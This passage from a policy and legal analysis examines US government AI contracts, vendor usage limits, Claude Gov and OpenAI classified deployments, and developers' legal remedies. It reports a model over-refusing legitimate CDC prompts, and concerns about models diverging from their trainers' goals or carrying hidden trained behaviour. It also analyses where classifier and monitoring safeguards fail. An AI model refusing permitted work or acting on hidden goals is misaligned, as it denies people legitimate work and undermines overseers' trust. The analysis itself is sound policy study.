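The precedence rule stayed, but it affected usage policies much less because there was no longer a general permission for them to conflict with. If an agency ordered a model to draft letters and an analyst used it to track people, the vendor's ban on tracking would not conflict with anything in the order. The tracking would probably fall outside the licence anyway. If the order specifically called for tracking people through location records, the ban would conflict with the order, which would take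 precedence.

The June draft therefore gave more influence to whoever writes the work description. Venable advised AI providers worried about how the government will use their systems to pay attention to the scope of each contract or order. A vague description such as "data analysis" would be risky for them because the agency could argue that it covers the analyst's job.

An agency could also try to write "any lawful use" into an individual order. The words "unless specified otherwise" may allow this, although they may apply only to the limit on commercially available features. Even if they do allow it, the vendor could refuse the order, which is easier than refusing a clause that GSA has put into every contract.

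Other changes reduced the burden on vendors. GSA replaced the flat ban on foreign AI with protections against control by foreign governments. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also lists a cap on shutdown costs, protection for trade secrets, and a right to written notice and a chance to fix problems before GSA could end a contract for cause.

### The final clause

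GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares it with the June draft and identifies three changes to the intellectual property terms, all of which help contractors keep rights in their own technology. None concerns the government's licence, so the June draft's narrower licence wording probably remains.

The clause still overrides conflicting vendor terms. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the overridden terms, which include company policies, terms of service and agreements that users accept by clicking or browsing. GSA added that the clause supplements the standard commercial terms rather than replacing them, and made an exception for applicable law and mandatory government clauses. According to Mondaq, these additions probably won't settle industry's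 complaint that federal rules are supposed to favour ordinary commercial terms.

| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes and scope of the contract or order | No reported change from June |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Forbidden, but no retraining required | Not among the reported licence rights | No reported ban |
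| Conflict with vendor terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails, subject to law and mandatory clauses |
| Companies further up the supply chain | Contractor answers for every service provider | Separate duties for four types of company | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Contracts covered | AI capabilities generally | A language model processes government data, with some exceptions | The government is buying a product with a language model as a material feature, and the model receives or produces its data |
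| Foreign AI | Forbidden | Protections against foreign-government control | Contractors must maximise use of US systems; some exemptions for open models |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles", naming diversity policies | Principles kept without naming those policies | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until performance problems are fixed | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |

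The new supply-chain rule follows a principle that Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had proposed over the summer: "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". A developer that never handles the government's data may therefore avoid the duties that contractors must pass down. Resellers have less protection. Legal 500 warns that contractors may remain responsible for models they don't control.

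The final clause gives agencies some information about safeguards. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, a contractor has seven days to report any material change that reduces a model's safety guardrails. The contractor must also report any material change that degrades performance, which might include adding a stricter filter that blocks legitimate work.

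### Where the clause applies

The final clause is a "class deviation", which lets GSA depart from its published regulation before formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* confirms that the clause became mandatory on 19 October for new GSA solicitations that meet its conditions. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comments.

Contracting officers can add the clause to older contracts but don't have to. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), which gives general instructions for GSA's rule changes, requires "appropriate consideration" for such an addition, meaning that the vendor gets something of value in return. Wiley reports that GSA intended to include the clause for Multiple Award Schedule contracts in Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November.

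As of late October 2026, no public report had identified a signed contract containing the clause. The clause applies to GSA's own purchasing, so it doesn't change the Department's classified-network agreements with OpenAI, Google and the others.

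## Can technical safeguards hold where contract words do not?

A filter can stop a request that the contract permits, before lawyers have to decide what "surveillance" means. OpenAI relies heavily on this point to defend its classified deal, because the published wording leaves most lawful uses open. But a filter protects a developer's limits only if the developer controls it or the customer agrees to leave it on.

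### How Claude Gov worked

Anthropic insisted on the firmest contractual limits, yet it had almost no technical control over Claude Gov once the model was in use. The August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the process. Anthropic trained each model and supplied it to the Department or to a defence contractor. The Department and outside cloud companies then tested it on prompts that imitated real work. Anthropic responded to their feedback but didn't run or supervise the tests. Once the Department had deployed a model, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, the company had to train a replacement, which then had to pass the same tests.

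If the analyst with the purchased location records had asked Claude Gov to profile everyone in a city, the monitor could only have recorded a risk score, which Anthropic couldn't read. The analyst would have got the profiles unless the model refused, and Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it. This is why the court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". The Department or its contractor might have used the scores to look for violations, but the order doesn't mention anyone doing so.

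These facts come from declarations by two Anthropic executives. The company had a motive to stress its lack of access, because Emil Michael had justified excluding it partly by saying it could disable Claude during a military operation. But the government, which has the deployed systems, didn't dispute the declarations, so they are fairly strong evidence. The same lack of access would also prevent Anthropic from switching Claude off when the customer breaks the usage policy.

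The model's training was the only remaining technical barrier. Unlike a filter, training stays with the model wherever it runs, including on networks that the developer can't reach. However, the Department tested each model before approving it, so the Department could reject a model that refused too much of its work. Training is also imprecise. The court noted that language models can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, especially when the models act with little supervision. One of Axios' sources similarly said that the companies don't fully understand how their models will respond in some situations.

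### What OpenAI says it controls

OpenAI claims to have kept the control that Anthropic lacked. By its account, the classified models run only on cloud servers, with a safety stack that OpenAI operates. OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, which it says lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says that it won't supply models without safety training. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI doesn't define that phrase, so the researchers might review suspicious requests every day or only advise on improvements.

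Outside evidence confirms a small part of this. The Intercept obtained a version of the agreement dated 27 February, which provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. Their stated job is to help government employees set up and use the system. They might notice misuse, but nothing in the published passages gives them power to stop it. A national security law expert whom Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical that the Department would keep OpenAI's staff meaningfully in the loop on sensitive work.

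The same document has the "System Oversight" section that the government blacked out. That section may contain the controls OpenAI describes, or it may cover the Department's own supervision of the system. The papers released so far for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence of a difference because The Intercept is still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements. Nothing The Intercept has published from OpenAI's agreement confirms the cloud-only restriction, the classifiers or the company's "full discretion" over them.

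### Safeguards on unclassified systems

Axios reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards on unclassified systems, but it didn't specify whether this meant usage policies, filters, trained refusals or all three.

OpenAI's description suggests that it replaced its ordinary safeguards with looser ones. Its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), published the same month, promised safeguards "at the model and platform level" that would support "all lawful uses". A filter designed to support all lawful uses can still block a plainly illegal request, but it shouldn't block the analyst's job if government lawyers have approved it. Later in February, OpenAI wrote that other developers had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It didn't name them, but the description fits Claude Gov.

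Axios also described all three models as already available on unclassified systems. That was premature for GenAI.mil, the Department's main platform for unclassified work. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the platform opened in December 2025 with only Gemini. ChatGPT was added at the end of August 2026, and the Department had still not announced a deployment of xAI's model. OpenAI and xAI may have supplied models through other unclassified systems, but for GenAI.mil, Axios's February report can only have described terms the two companies had agreed to, not models already deployed.

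ChatGPT went through months of security testing before its launch. A former defence official told Nextgov that one agency builds the protected environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Those tests protect the Department's data but don't show whether the model would refuse to profile Americans.

| Deployment | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop | Basis |
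|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Nothing after deployment, apart from what the model's training leads it to refuse | Court record; undisputed |
| OpenAI, classified | Enough to check its red lines, by its own account | Whatever its classifiers block, by its own account | Company statement; the redacted contract confirms embedded engineers |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Unknown; the data stay in a government environment | Unknown, but the safeguards support "all lawful uses" | Company statement |
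| Google, classified | Unknown | Probably little that the government wants to do, since Google must help adjust its filters on request | One press report |
| xAI, classified | Unknown | Unknown | No published technical terms |

### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs "edge deployment", which means running the model on a computer in the weapon itself. The argument has some merit. If a drone depends on a model in a distant data centre, an enemy can disable it by jamming the connection. A large model also responds too slowly for shooting down an incoming missile. Nextgov reported that OpenAI has similarly said ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs connectivity and a lot of computing power.

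But the Department's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on where the computer is, and Astral Codex Ten is right that a model in the cloud could steer a drone. In the earlier example of 50 drones, the model picks a vehicle from the video and sends back an instruction to fire. Even if that takes ten seconds, the drone could still hit a parked truck.

Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out weapons that must react almost instantly or keep working without a connection, but not slower weapons with a reliable link. To exclude those, OpenAI would need a filter that blocks target selection or a contract term that forbids it.

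OpenAI has set that kind of limit before. In the Pentagon's contest for drone software, it offered to turn voice commands into digital instructions but excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection, according to Axios. Such a limit applies wherever the model runs, but the published passages of the classified agreement don't include one.

Much military work also takes place far from the weapon. In Emirates 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*, Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, describes people behind monitors in command centres making complicated decisions about confusing, fast-moving situations. A command centre can have the connectivity a cloud model needs. A model there could propose targets all day without becoming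 part of a fully autonomous weapon, provided an officer approved each one.

OpenAI's cloud-only architecture also restricts only OpenAI's models. DW notes that Reflection, which signed an agreement for classified networks in May, makes open-source AI. A customer with an open model's weights can run the model on its own hardware, without a safety stack operated by the developer. There is no public evidence that the Department has put one of Reflection's models in a weapon, but OpenAI's cloud-only promise wouldn't prevent it.

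### Can a classifier recognise a forbidden purpose?

A classifier works from material such as the request, the attached data and perhaps the earlier conversation, which may not show why the request was made. An analyst looking for a foreign agent might ask which phones were near two addresses on the same evening. An officer tracing a missing soldier might ask the same question, as might an official trying to identify people who went to a protest. The records may also not show which phones belong to Americans.

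Even a fairly accurate classifier would make many mistakes if forbidden requests are rare. Suppose users send 100,000 requests for data analysis in a day, and 100 have a forbidden purpose. The classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 forbidden requests and 999 legitimate ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be right. If it blocked everything it flagged, it would stop almost a thousand legitimate jobs a day and still miss ten forbidden ones. (These numbers are invented, since no developer has published error rates for its military classifiers.)

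The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) asked whether technical guardrails can prevent the use of AI for mass surveillance and answered "No", because they don't always work as designed. That is right if "prevent" means stopping every case, but a filter that misses some requests can still make a large programme difficult to run. Scale is easier to detect than purpose. If one office generates 200,000 profiles of people in the same city in a week, the total is suspicious whatever reason the office gives. Noticing it requires someone to see activity across many requests. OpenAI claims to have that visibility, and Anthropic didn't have it with Claude Gov.

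The wording of a prohibition affects how well software can enforce it. Anthropic's ban on *mass* surveillance depends partly on scale, which software can measure. OpenAI's March amendment forbids *intentional* surveillance of Americans, so a classifier would have to guess what the user intends. Weapons raise a similar problem, because a model asked to pick out a vehicle in a video frame can't tell whether an officer will check its answer before anyone fires.

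Human reviewers could help by asking the analyst for a request's purpose and legal authority. This is the strongest argument for OpenAI's combination of software and cleared staff. But the reviewers would need permission to read classified requests, and in the example above they would have more than a thousand to check each day. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many reviewers it has or what happens when they and a military user disagree.

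### When a filter blocks a lawful request

Astral Codex Ten concluded that OpenAI could enforce its red lines only if its safeguards are allowed to block some lawful uses. Boaz Barak of OpenAI suggested that they are. Astral Codex Ten found it odd that the company didn't present this permission as central to its approach or publish the term that guarantees it. The omission matters because the same contract lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes".

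If a government lawyer approves the analyst's job and OpenAI's classifier blocks it, the Department could complain that it bought the right to use the model for anything lawful and that OpenAI is withholding part of what it sold. OpenAI could answer that permission to use a system isn't a promise that the system will perform every task. It could add that the permission is subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which might include its filters.

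Based on the published contract wording, OpenAI has the better argument. A software licence doesn't normally guarantee that the software can do everything the customer is allowed to do with it. The General Services Administration seems to have noticed this gap, because its March draft combined a lawful-purpose licence with a separate ban on refusals based on a vendor's policies. But OpenAI's argument could fail if an unpublished part of the contract sets a standard for how often the model must comply.

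The request for "minimal refusal rates" would have been such a standard. The Intercept had asked the government only for executed contracts. It also obtained a paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, that records OpenAI's agreement to a contract version with the same number as the disputed document. These facts cast some doubt on the explanation that the document was a draft, but they don't disprove it, because the two sides could have removed the wording and kept the version number.

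A filter can cause trouble for a developer even if it doesn't breach the contract, as happened after the commercial version of Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The court order doesn't describe the prompts, but the refusals may be an example of the classifier problem, in which a legitimate user and a dangerous one send similar text. A health agency's questions about dangerous diseases can resemble those of someone planning to spread one.

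The order doesn't explain whether Anthropic and its partners solved the problem by changing the filters, switching to another model or giving the agency an exemption. Their solution took account of the agency's "mission and expertise", which a filter can't detect from a prompt. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC considered the limits malicious or negligent, or was unhappy with the solution.

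The government nevertheless repeatedly cited the refusals, an ordinary false alarm, in court as one reason the Department had lost trust in Anthropic. The district court rejected the argument, though a federal appeals court later denied Anthropic's challenge to a separate designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Department objects to the values trained into a model as well as to filters. Michael complained on CNBC in March about a company whose model has "a different policy preference", as quoted in BroBible's *Defense Department Official Lays Waste To Claude AI As Supply Chain Risk*. The government later told the district court that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivery. A military customer has good reason to worry about hidden behaviour, since a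 model that unexpectedly refuses an order could endanger soldiers. But the court held that the statute behind the designation is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. A developer can answer a charge of sabotage much better if it tells the Department in advance which lawful requests its model will refuse, although the Department can then decline to buy the model.

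## What can a developer do in court if the government breaks a limit?

If a filter misses a forbidden request, or there is no filter, the developer's remaining protection is the contract. A developer can usually sue the government for money. It is much less likely to get a court order that stops the misuse, and it takes a legal risk if it cuts off service itself. Software companies have won money from the government for broken licence terms, but only after years of litigation, and they got far less than they asked for.

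### From discovery to a claim

Suppose an Army command uses OpenAI's model to profile phone owners in an American city, which the March amendment probably forbids. OpenAI first has to find out, through its embedded engineers or classifiers. A developer without that access would have to rely on a leak.

If the agreement is an ordinary procurement contract, the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 requires the developer to send a written claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency the developer is accusing, before it can go to court. Under the government's rewritten purchasing rules, in the Department of Energy's *RFO Part 33 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025), a claim can ask for money or for an interpretation of the contract. The developer normally has six years to submit the claim from when it knew, or should have known, about the events behind it.

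If the developer seeks more than $100,000, it must certify that its supporting data are accurate and complete to the best of its knowledge. This is difficult for a company that knows about the misuse only from a newspaper.

The officer has 60 days to decide a certified claim or tell the developer when a decision will come. The law treats a missed deadline as a denial, so the agency can't block a lawsuit by staying silent. The developer then has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals, or 12 months to sue in the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, reviews the decisions of both.

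### Money rather than an order to stop

Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. In the Tucker Act of 1887, Congress consented to contract suits for money. The Court of Federal Claims generally can't issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, except in disputes over who should win a contract. Federal district courts can issue injunctions, but under *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982) they must dismiss claims against the government that are essentially about a contract. Anthropic's lawsuits avoid this obstacle because they challenge the company's exclusion rather than a breach of its terms.

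The closest substitute for an injunction is a declaration. Once the contracting officer has decided a claim, a board or the Court of Federal Claims can sometimes declare what a disputed term means. If it ruled that "tracking" includes a single search of location records, the Department's lawyers would find it hard to keep approving the searches, even though the ruling wouldn't order the Army command to stop them.

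Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. A developer may not lose money when the government misuses its model, because the Department has paid for the service and the developer has lost no sale. OpenAI could argue that other customers left when they heard about the misuse, but courts often treat profits lost on other business as too remote to recover, so OpenAI could prove the breach and still receive almost nothing.

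### Two software-licence cases

Copyright law provides another way to measure the loss. If the government infringes a copyright, the owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The statute allows no other lawsuit against the government for infringement, so the owner can't get an injunction either.

Bitmanagement, a German company, supplied the Navy with a program for viewing its bases in three dimensions. In 2012 the two sides agreed that the Navy could install the program on any number of computers, but only 20 people could use it at once. A tracking program called Flexera was supposed to enforce the cap. The Navy then made the program available on more than 429,000 computers, and Flexera failed to limit the number of users.

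Bitmanagement sued in 2016 and lost at trial because the court found that the Navy had Bitmanagement's implied permission to copy the program. In 2021 the Federal Circuit held that this permission depended on the Navy using Flexera, so the copying was infringement. The company wanted $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85.9 million. The trial court instead worked out what licence the two sides would have negotiated to cover the Navy's actual use. It awarded $154,400, based on 597 extra single-computer licences plus a licence for shared use. The Federal Circuit upheld that award, about 0.2% of the claim, in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025).

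*4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States*, a 2026 Federal Circuit decision, concerned software that was copied beyond the terms of its licence. In 2013 the government licensed TETRA, a program for combining medical records, for a project of the defence and veterans' departments. The licence allowed one backup copy. TETRA had tools for detecting unauthorised copying, but turning them on would have created security risks on government networks, so the government monitored its own compliance. The government's contractor made thousands of unauthorised copies.

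4DD, the developer, found out within months that the government had exceeded its licence. In March 2015 the government settled for about $1.7 million, which covered 168 extra processor cores. During the negotiations, an official had ordered the deletion of every copy of the software at a government test centre, and nobody counted those copies. 4DD learned about the deletion only after it sued. The trial court ordered about $1.1 million in sanctions and drew conclusions against the government from the missing evidence. It found that the government had exceeded its licence by 290,334 cores and 171,421 user seats.

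4DD asked for more than $5 billion and won $12.7 million. In July 2026, eleven years after 4DD filed the case, the Federal Circuit approved the trial court's method of setting damages by imagining a negotiation, but sent the case back. The trial judge had wrongly counted the project's later cancellation against 4DD, since nobody could have foreseen it when the copying began. He had also used a $150,000 figure from the penalties for wilful infringement, which courts can't impose on the government.

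| Case | Limit the government broke | Claimed | Awarded at trial | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bitmanagement* | Use of a tracker to cap simultaneous users | $85.9 million | $154,400 | Upheld in January 2025 |
| *4DD* | A ban on copying, apart from one backup | More than $5 billion | $12.7 million | Partly overturned and sent back in July 2026 |

The evidence problem in *4DD* would be worse with a classified AI model. The best proof of misuse would be the log of prompts, which may be stored on a network the Department controls. A court can penalise an agency for deleting the log, but only if the developer already knows enough to sue.

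### From limits on copying to limits on purpose

The courts in these cases could count computers, cores or users. Using a model for a forbidden purpose doesn't necessarily create an extra copy to count. When the Army analyst uses the model to profile a city, it runs on the same servers as when a clerk uses it to draft a letter.

Copyright also covers only certain acts, such as copying, modifying or distributing a work. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), about a program that played a video game automatically, another federal appeals court held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the term limits the scope of the licence and the breach involves one of those acts. Any other breach is only a contract matter. The decision doesn't bind the Court of Federal Claims, but government lawyers would certainly cite it against a developer whose complaint was about surveillance.

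A copyright claim would be especially hard for OpenAI if, as it says, its models run only in the cloud, because the Department might send prompts without ever copying a model. Anthropic delivered Claude Gov to the Department or its contractors, so it could have pointed to actual copies. Running a program also creates temporary copies in a computer's memory, but the trial court in *4DD* valued those copies at zero. It also isn't settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, since an automated training process sets them.

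If a developer overcame all these obstacles, the court would have to decide what it would have charged for permission to profile Americans, even if it would have refused at any price. In *4DD*, the Federal Circuit let the trial court consider that a cheaper program could do some of the same work, which weakened 4DD's bargaining position. The government could make the same argument using Grok, because xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses and no public evidence shows that it charged extra for them. The court might then decide that the permission was worth very little.

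The profiles' value to the Army wouldn't raise the damages much either. The Federal Circuit explained in *Bitmanagement* that damages depend on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. The law guarantees a minimum award for infringement, but it starts at $750.

### Prototype agreements and platform partners

The Contract Disputes Act doesn't cover other transaction agreements because they aren't procurement contracts. Unless the parties write in similar rules, the developer has no 60-day deadline to rely on and no right to appeal to a board. It has to follow the agreement's disputes clause, which often sends the complaint to a more senior official at the same agency.

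After that, the developer could try to sue for money under the Tucker Act. Courts have issued few decisions on these agreements, and judges have disagreed about which disputes over them the Court of Federal Claims can hear. A declaration would be even harder to get, because the court can normally decide disputes that aren't about money only if a contracting officer has issued a decision under the Contract Disputes Act. The developer can also bargain for remedies, such as a right to suspend service. The passages that OpenAI has published don't include a disputes clause.

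A developer that sells through a partner usually has no contract with the agency, so it can't file a claim under the Act. It can sue the partner for breaking the usage policy. It can also ask the partner to bring a claim against the agency on its behalf, but a partner that depends on government business has good reason to refuse. Anthropic would probably have faced this problem if the Department had broken one of its two prohibitions while using a version of Claude supplied by Palantir.

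*Avue Technologies v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2024) may help developers that sell through resellers a little. Avue had sold software to the Food and Drug Administration through a reseller and accused the agency of breaking the user licence. The Federal Circuit held that Avue's claim to have a contract with the government was serious enough for a board to hear the case, but left the board to decide whether the claim was correct.

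Copyright claims avoid the problem because the owner doesn't need a contract with the government to sue. 4DD had sold TETRA through a reseller, and a contractor had made the copies, but 4DD could still sue the United States directly because the government had authorised or consented to the contractor's use.

### Could OpenAI end the contract?

"As with any contract", OpenAI writes of its agreement with the government, "we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms." This is true of a serious violation but not a minor one, and federal contracts have a further rule that most private contracts lack.

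In *Kiewit-Turner, A Joint Venture v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2014), the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals (CBCA) held that a contractor may stop work after a "material" breach, meaning one that concerns "a matter of vital importance" or the essence of the contract. The department had promised the builders of a Colorado hospital a design that they could build for $582.8 million, but it never provided one. By June 2013, the builders thought the cost could reach $1.085 billion. They asked the board to declare that they could stop work, and the board agreed.

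To decide whether the breach was material, the board considered:

- how much of the expected benefit the builders had lost;
- whether money could make up for it;
- how much the government would lose if the work stopped;
- whether the government was likely to fix the problem;
- whether it had acted fairly and in good faith.

OpenAI would have a reasonable case for ending the contract if an Army command profiled a whole city and the Department defended the profiling. The two sides amended their agreement within days to add the ban on domestic surveillance, which suggests that the ban was central to the deal. Money would also be a poor substitute for keeping the promise. But if one analyst ran a forbidden search and a superior stopped it the next day, the breach almost certainly wouldn't justify ending the contract.

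Almost all federal contracts also require the contractor to keep working during a dispute, according to the law-firm network TELFA, which therefore called the board's answer on stopping work unusual. The standard clause, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" until any claim "arising under the contract" is resolved. According to the Department of Energy text, a claim arises under the contract if one of the contract's ordinary clauses already provides the relief, such as a price increase for extra work. A claim that the government broke a surveillance ban probably doesn't meet that test, so the standard clause may not force OpenAI to continue.

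But a stricter version of the clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *48.52.233-1 Disputes*, extends the duty to keep performing to any claim "relating to" the contract, which clearly includes a breach claim. The Department's purchasing rules, in DFARS's *233.215 Contract clauses*, require this version for missile systems, combat vehicles and their electronics, and whenever the contracting officer determines that continued performance is "vital to the national security". An officer could easily determine that about a model on classified networks.

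According to a post on LexBlog, a material breach by the government excuses the contractor from the duty to continue. That exception is less certain under the stricter version, where the contractor has promised to keep working through this kind of dispute. Either way, the developer would have to judge whether the breach was material before any court did. If it stopped work and a board later disagreed, the developer itself would be in breach. The government could then terminate the contract for default and might charge the developer for the added cost of a replacement.

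The Colorado builders avoided this risk by continuing under protest. They complained in March 2013 that they couldn't build the project within the agreed price, and the board ruled in December 2014. The protest mattered because, as the CBCA noted, a contractor that continues without objecting may keep only a claim for damages. A developer that did the same would keep supplying its model to the office it accused of misuse until it got a ruling.

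OpenAI may have negotiated an express right to terminate. If so, its statement could be right, but outsiders can't check this. OpenAI may also be able to cut off access in practice, since it says it runs the safety stack. That would stop the misuse faster than any court could, but OpenAI would then have to defend itself against a claim that it had abandoned the contract.

### Secret evidence and sovereign acts

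Courts can hear classified evidence in closed proceedings with cleared lawyers, so secrecy doesn't automatically end a case, though the state secrets privilege sometimes does. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of a department can withhold evidence, sometimes even from the judge, if there is a reasonable danger that releasing it would expose military secrets.

The Supreme Court applied the state secrets privilege to a contract dispute in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011). The Navy had cancelled the A-12 stealth aircraft and blamed its contractors for falling behind. The contractors replied that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The courts couldn't examine that defence without exposing secrets, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been on the day the lawsuit began. Neither could recover money from the other in court.

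If OpenAI sued over classified surveillance, the Department could argue that proving whom it had profiled, and why, would reveal intelligence methods. If the court then left both parties where they stood, OpenAI would in effect lose, because it was the one asking for a change.

The sovereign acts doctrine protects the government when a general law or order prevents it from keeping a contract. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, but a government embargo on rail shipments of silk delayed delivery until the price had fallen. He couldn't recover his loss, because the embargo applied to everyone. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court limited the doctrine by refusing to apply it to a law whose main effect was to release the government from its own promises.

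The Department could therefore rely on the doctrine if Congress passed an emergency law requiring a kind of surveillance that the contract forbids. A law that only permitted the surveillance would be a weak excuse, because the Department could obey both by not carrying out the surveillance. An order aimed specifically at AI developers' usage limits would also be a weak excuse, because it would look like an attempt to escape the contracts.

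### People harmed by the use

The people in the Army analyst's profiles would have a stronger personal interest in the surveillance ban than OpenAI would, but they probably couldn't enforce it because they aren't parties to the contract. Courts let an outsider enforce a government contract only if the parties intended to benefit that person directly, and a general benefit to the public isn't enough.

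They could sue under the Constitution or a privacy statute instead, but, like the civilians in *Laird v. Tatum*, they would first have to show actual or imminent harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they feared the government would intercept their conversations with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, five to four, because the challengers couldn't show that interception was "certainly impending".

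Even a person who could prove that the analyst had profiled them might have no claim, because if the analyst used purchased location records, the Department might have broken only the contract. Only the developer, or a partner acting for it, could then sue over the breach, and the developer would have to decide whether to sue a major customer on behalf of people who might never learn of the profiling.

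## What has happened when usage limits were tested in practice?

A developer can also enforce a limit without going to court, by refusing a use in advance or switching off a service. In 2025 Anthropic refused to let some contractors use Claude for police surveillance, and Microsoft disabled cloud services that an Israeli military unit was using. The US military's use of Claude in Venezuela and Iran in early 2026 caused a bigger political dispute, although neither operation is known to have broken Anthropic's limits.

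### Police surveillance

*Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had recently turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies and wouldn't make an exception to its usage policy for certain tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. The policy also limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude. The account comes from two anonymous senior officials, and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public doesn't know which contractors asked or exactly what they wanted to do.

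The officials complained that the policy was vague, and worried that Anthropic was enforcing it selectively for political reasons. They had a point about the vagueness, because the policy didn't define "domestic surveillance" for police work. But Gizmodo's *Anthropic wants to be the one good AI company in Trump's America* quotes a more specific term, which banned using Claude to "track a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent". Suspects rarely consent to surveillance, so on its face this term ruled out most police tracking, even with a warrant. If the analyst with the purchased location records had worked for an FBI contractor under this policy, they would have been barred from using Claude to follow individuals.

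OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Albergotti took to allow legal monitoring by police. Because the policy prohibited only "unauthorized" monitoring, whoever can authorise the monitoring decides what is acceptable.

Anthropic could enforce its ban without any technical control because the contractors asked first.

The refusals mattered more because the contractors had few alternatives. According to the officials, Claude was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret work. Albergotti also argued that agencies don't expect this kind of limit in software. An agency can use Excel without worrying about whether it is counting weapons or pencils, but it could buy an AI model and then discover that it can't use it for part of its work. That description of office software is fair, though the government's software licences have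 long limited the number of copies or users. Buyers can learn of such limits in advance from a published policy, but only if they can tell what it forbids.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters relayed the story but couldn't immediately verify it. The Axios article *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources of its own, who said the military used Claude during the raid as well as in preparing for it. Axios couldn't confirm what Claude did, but the military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

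These reports give no indication that the raid broke either of Anthropic's two prohibitions. Cuba and Venezuela said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel died, but Anthropic's policy banned lethal autonomous warfare, not every use of Claude in a lethal operation. One source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with the policy.

The dispute was about whether Anthropic had objected to the raid. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Department, or with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical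 matters".

In a 17 March declaration in the lawsuit over Anthropic's exclusion, Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, described a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls this the "Operation Incident". It is probably the episode the official described, because the details match and the comment came before the strikes on Iran. The court found that the record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, about law or morality, or about something else. Michael didn't identify any attempt to stop the use. The government didn't dispute that, before it took any action against Anthropic, Amodei had told the Department that the company had no objection.

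Both accounts could be partly true. Someone at Anthropic may have asked Palantir about Claude's role during a technical conversation, and someone at Palantir or the Department may have taken it as criticism. Anthropic's denial makes an exception for technical discussions, which could cover such a question. The evidence doesn't support the more serious suggestion that Anthropic tried to interfere with an operation. Michael himself wrote in March that the contract "clearly permitted" the use that Anthropic's leadership had questioned.

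Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts, so asking a partner was one of the few ways it could check whether users were following its policy. Its spokesperson told Axios that it worked closely with partners to ensure compliance. But the senior official responded to the reported question by saying the Department needed to re-evaluate any company that would jeopardise its forces' success in the field. Michael then cited the episode in his memorandum justifying Anthropic's exclusion.

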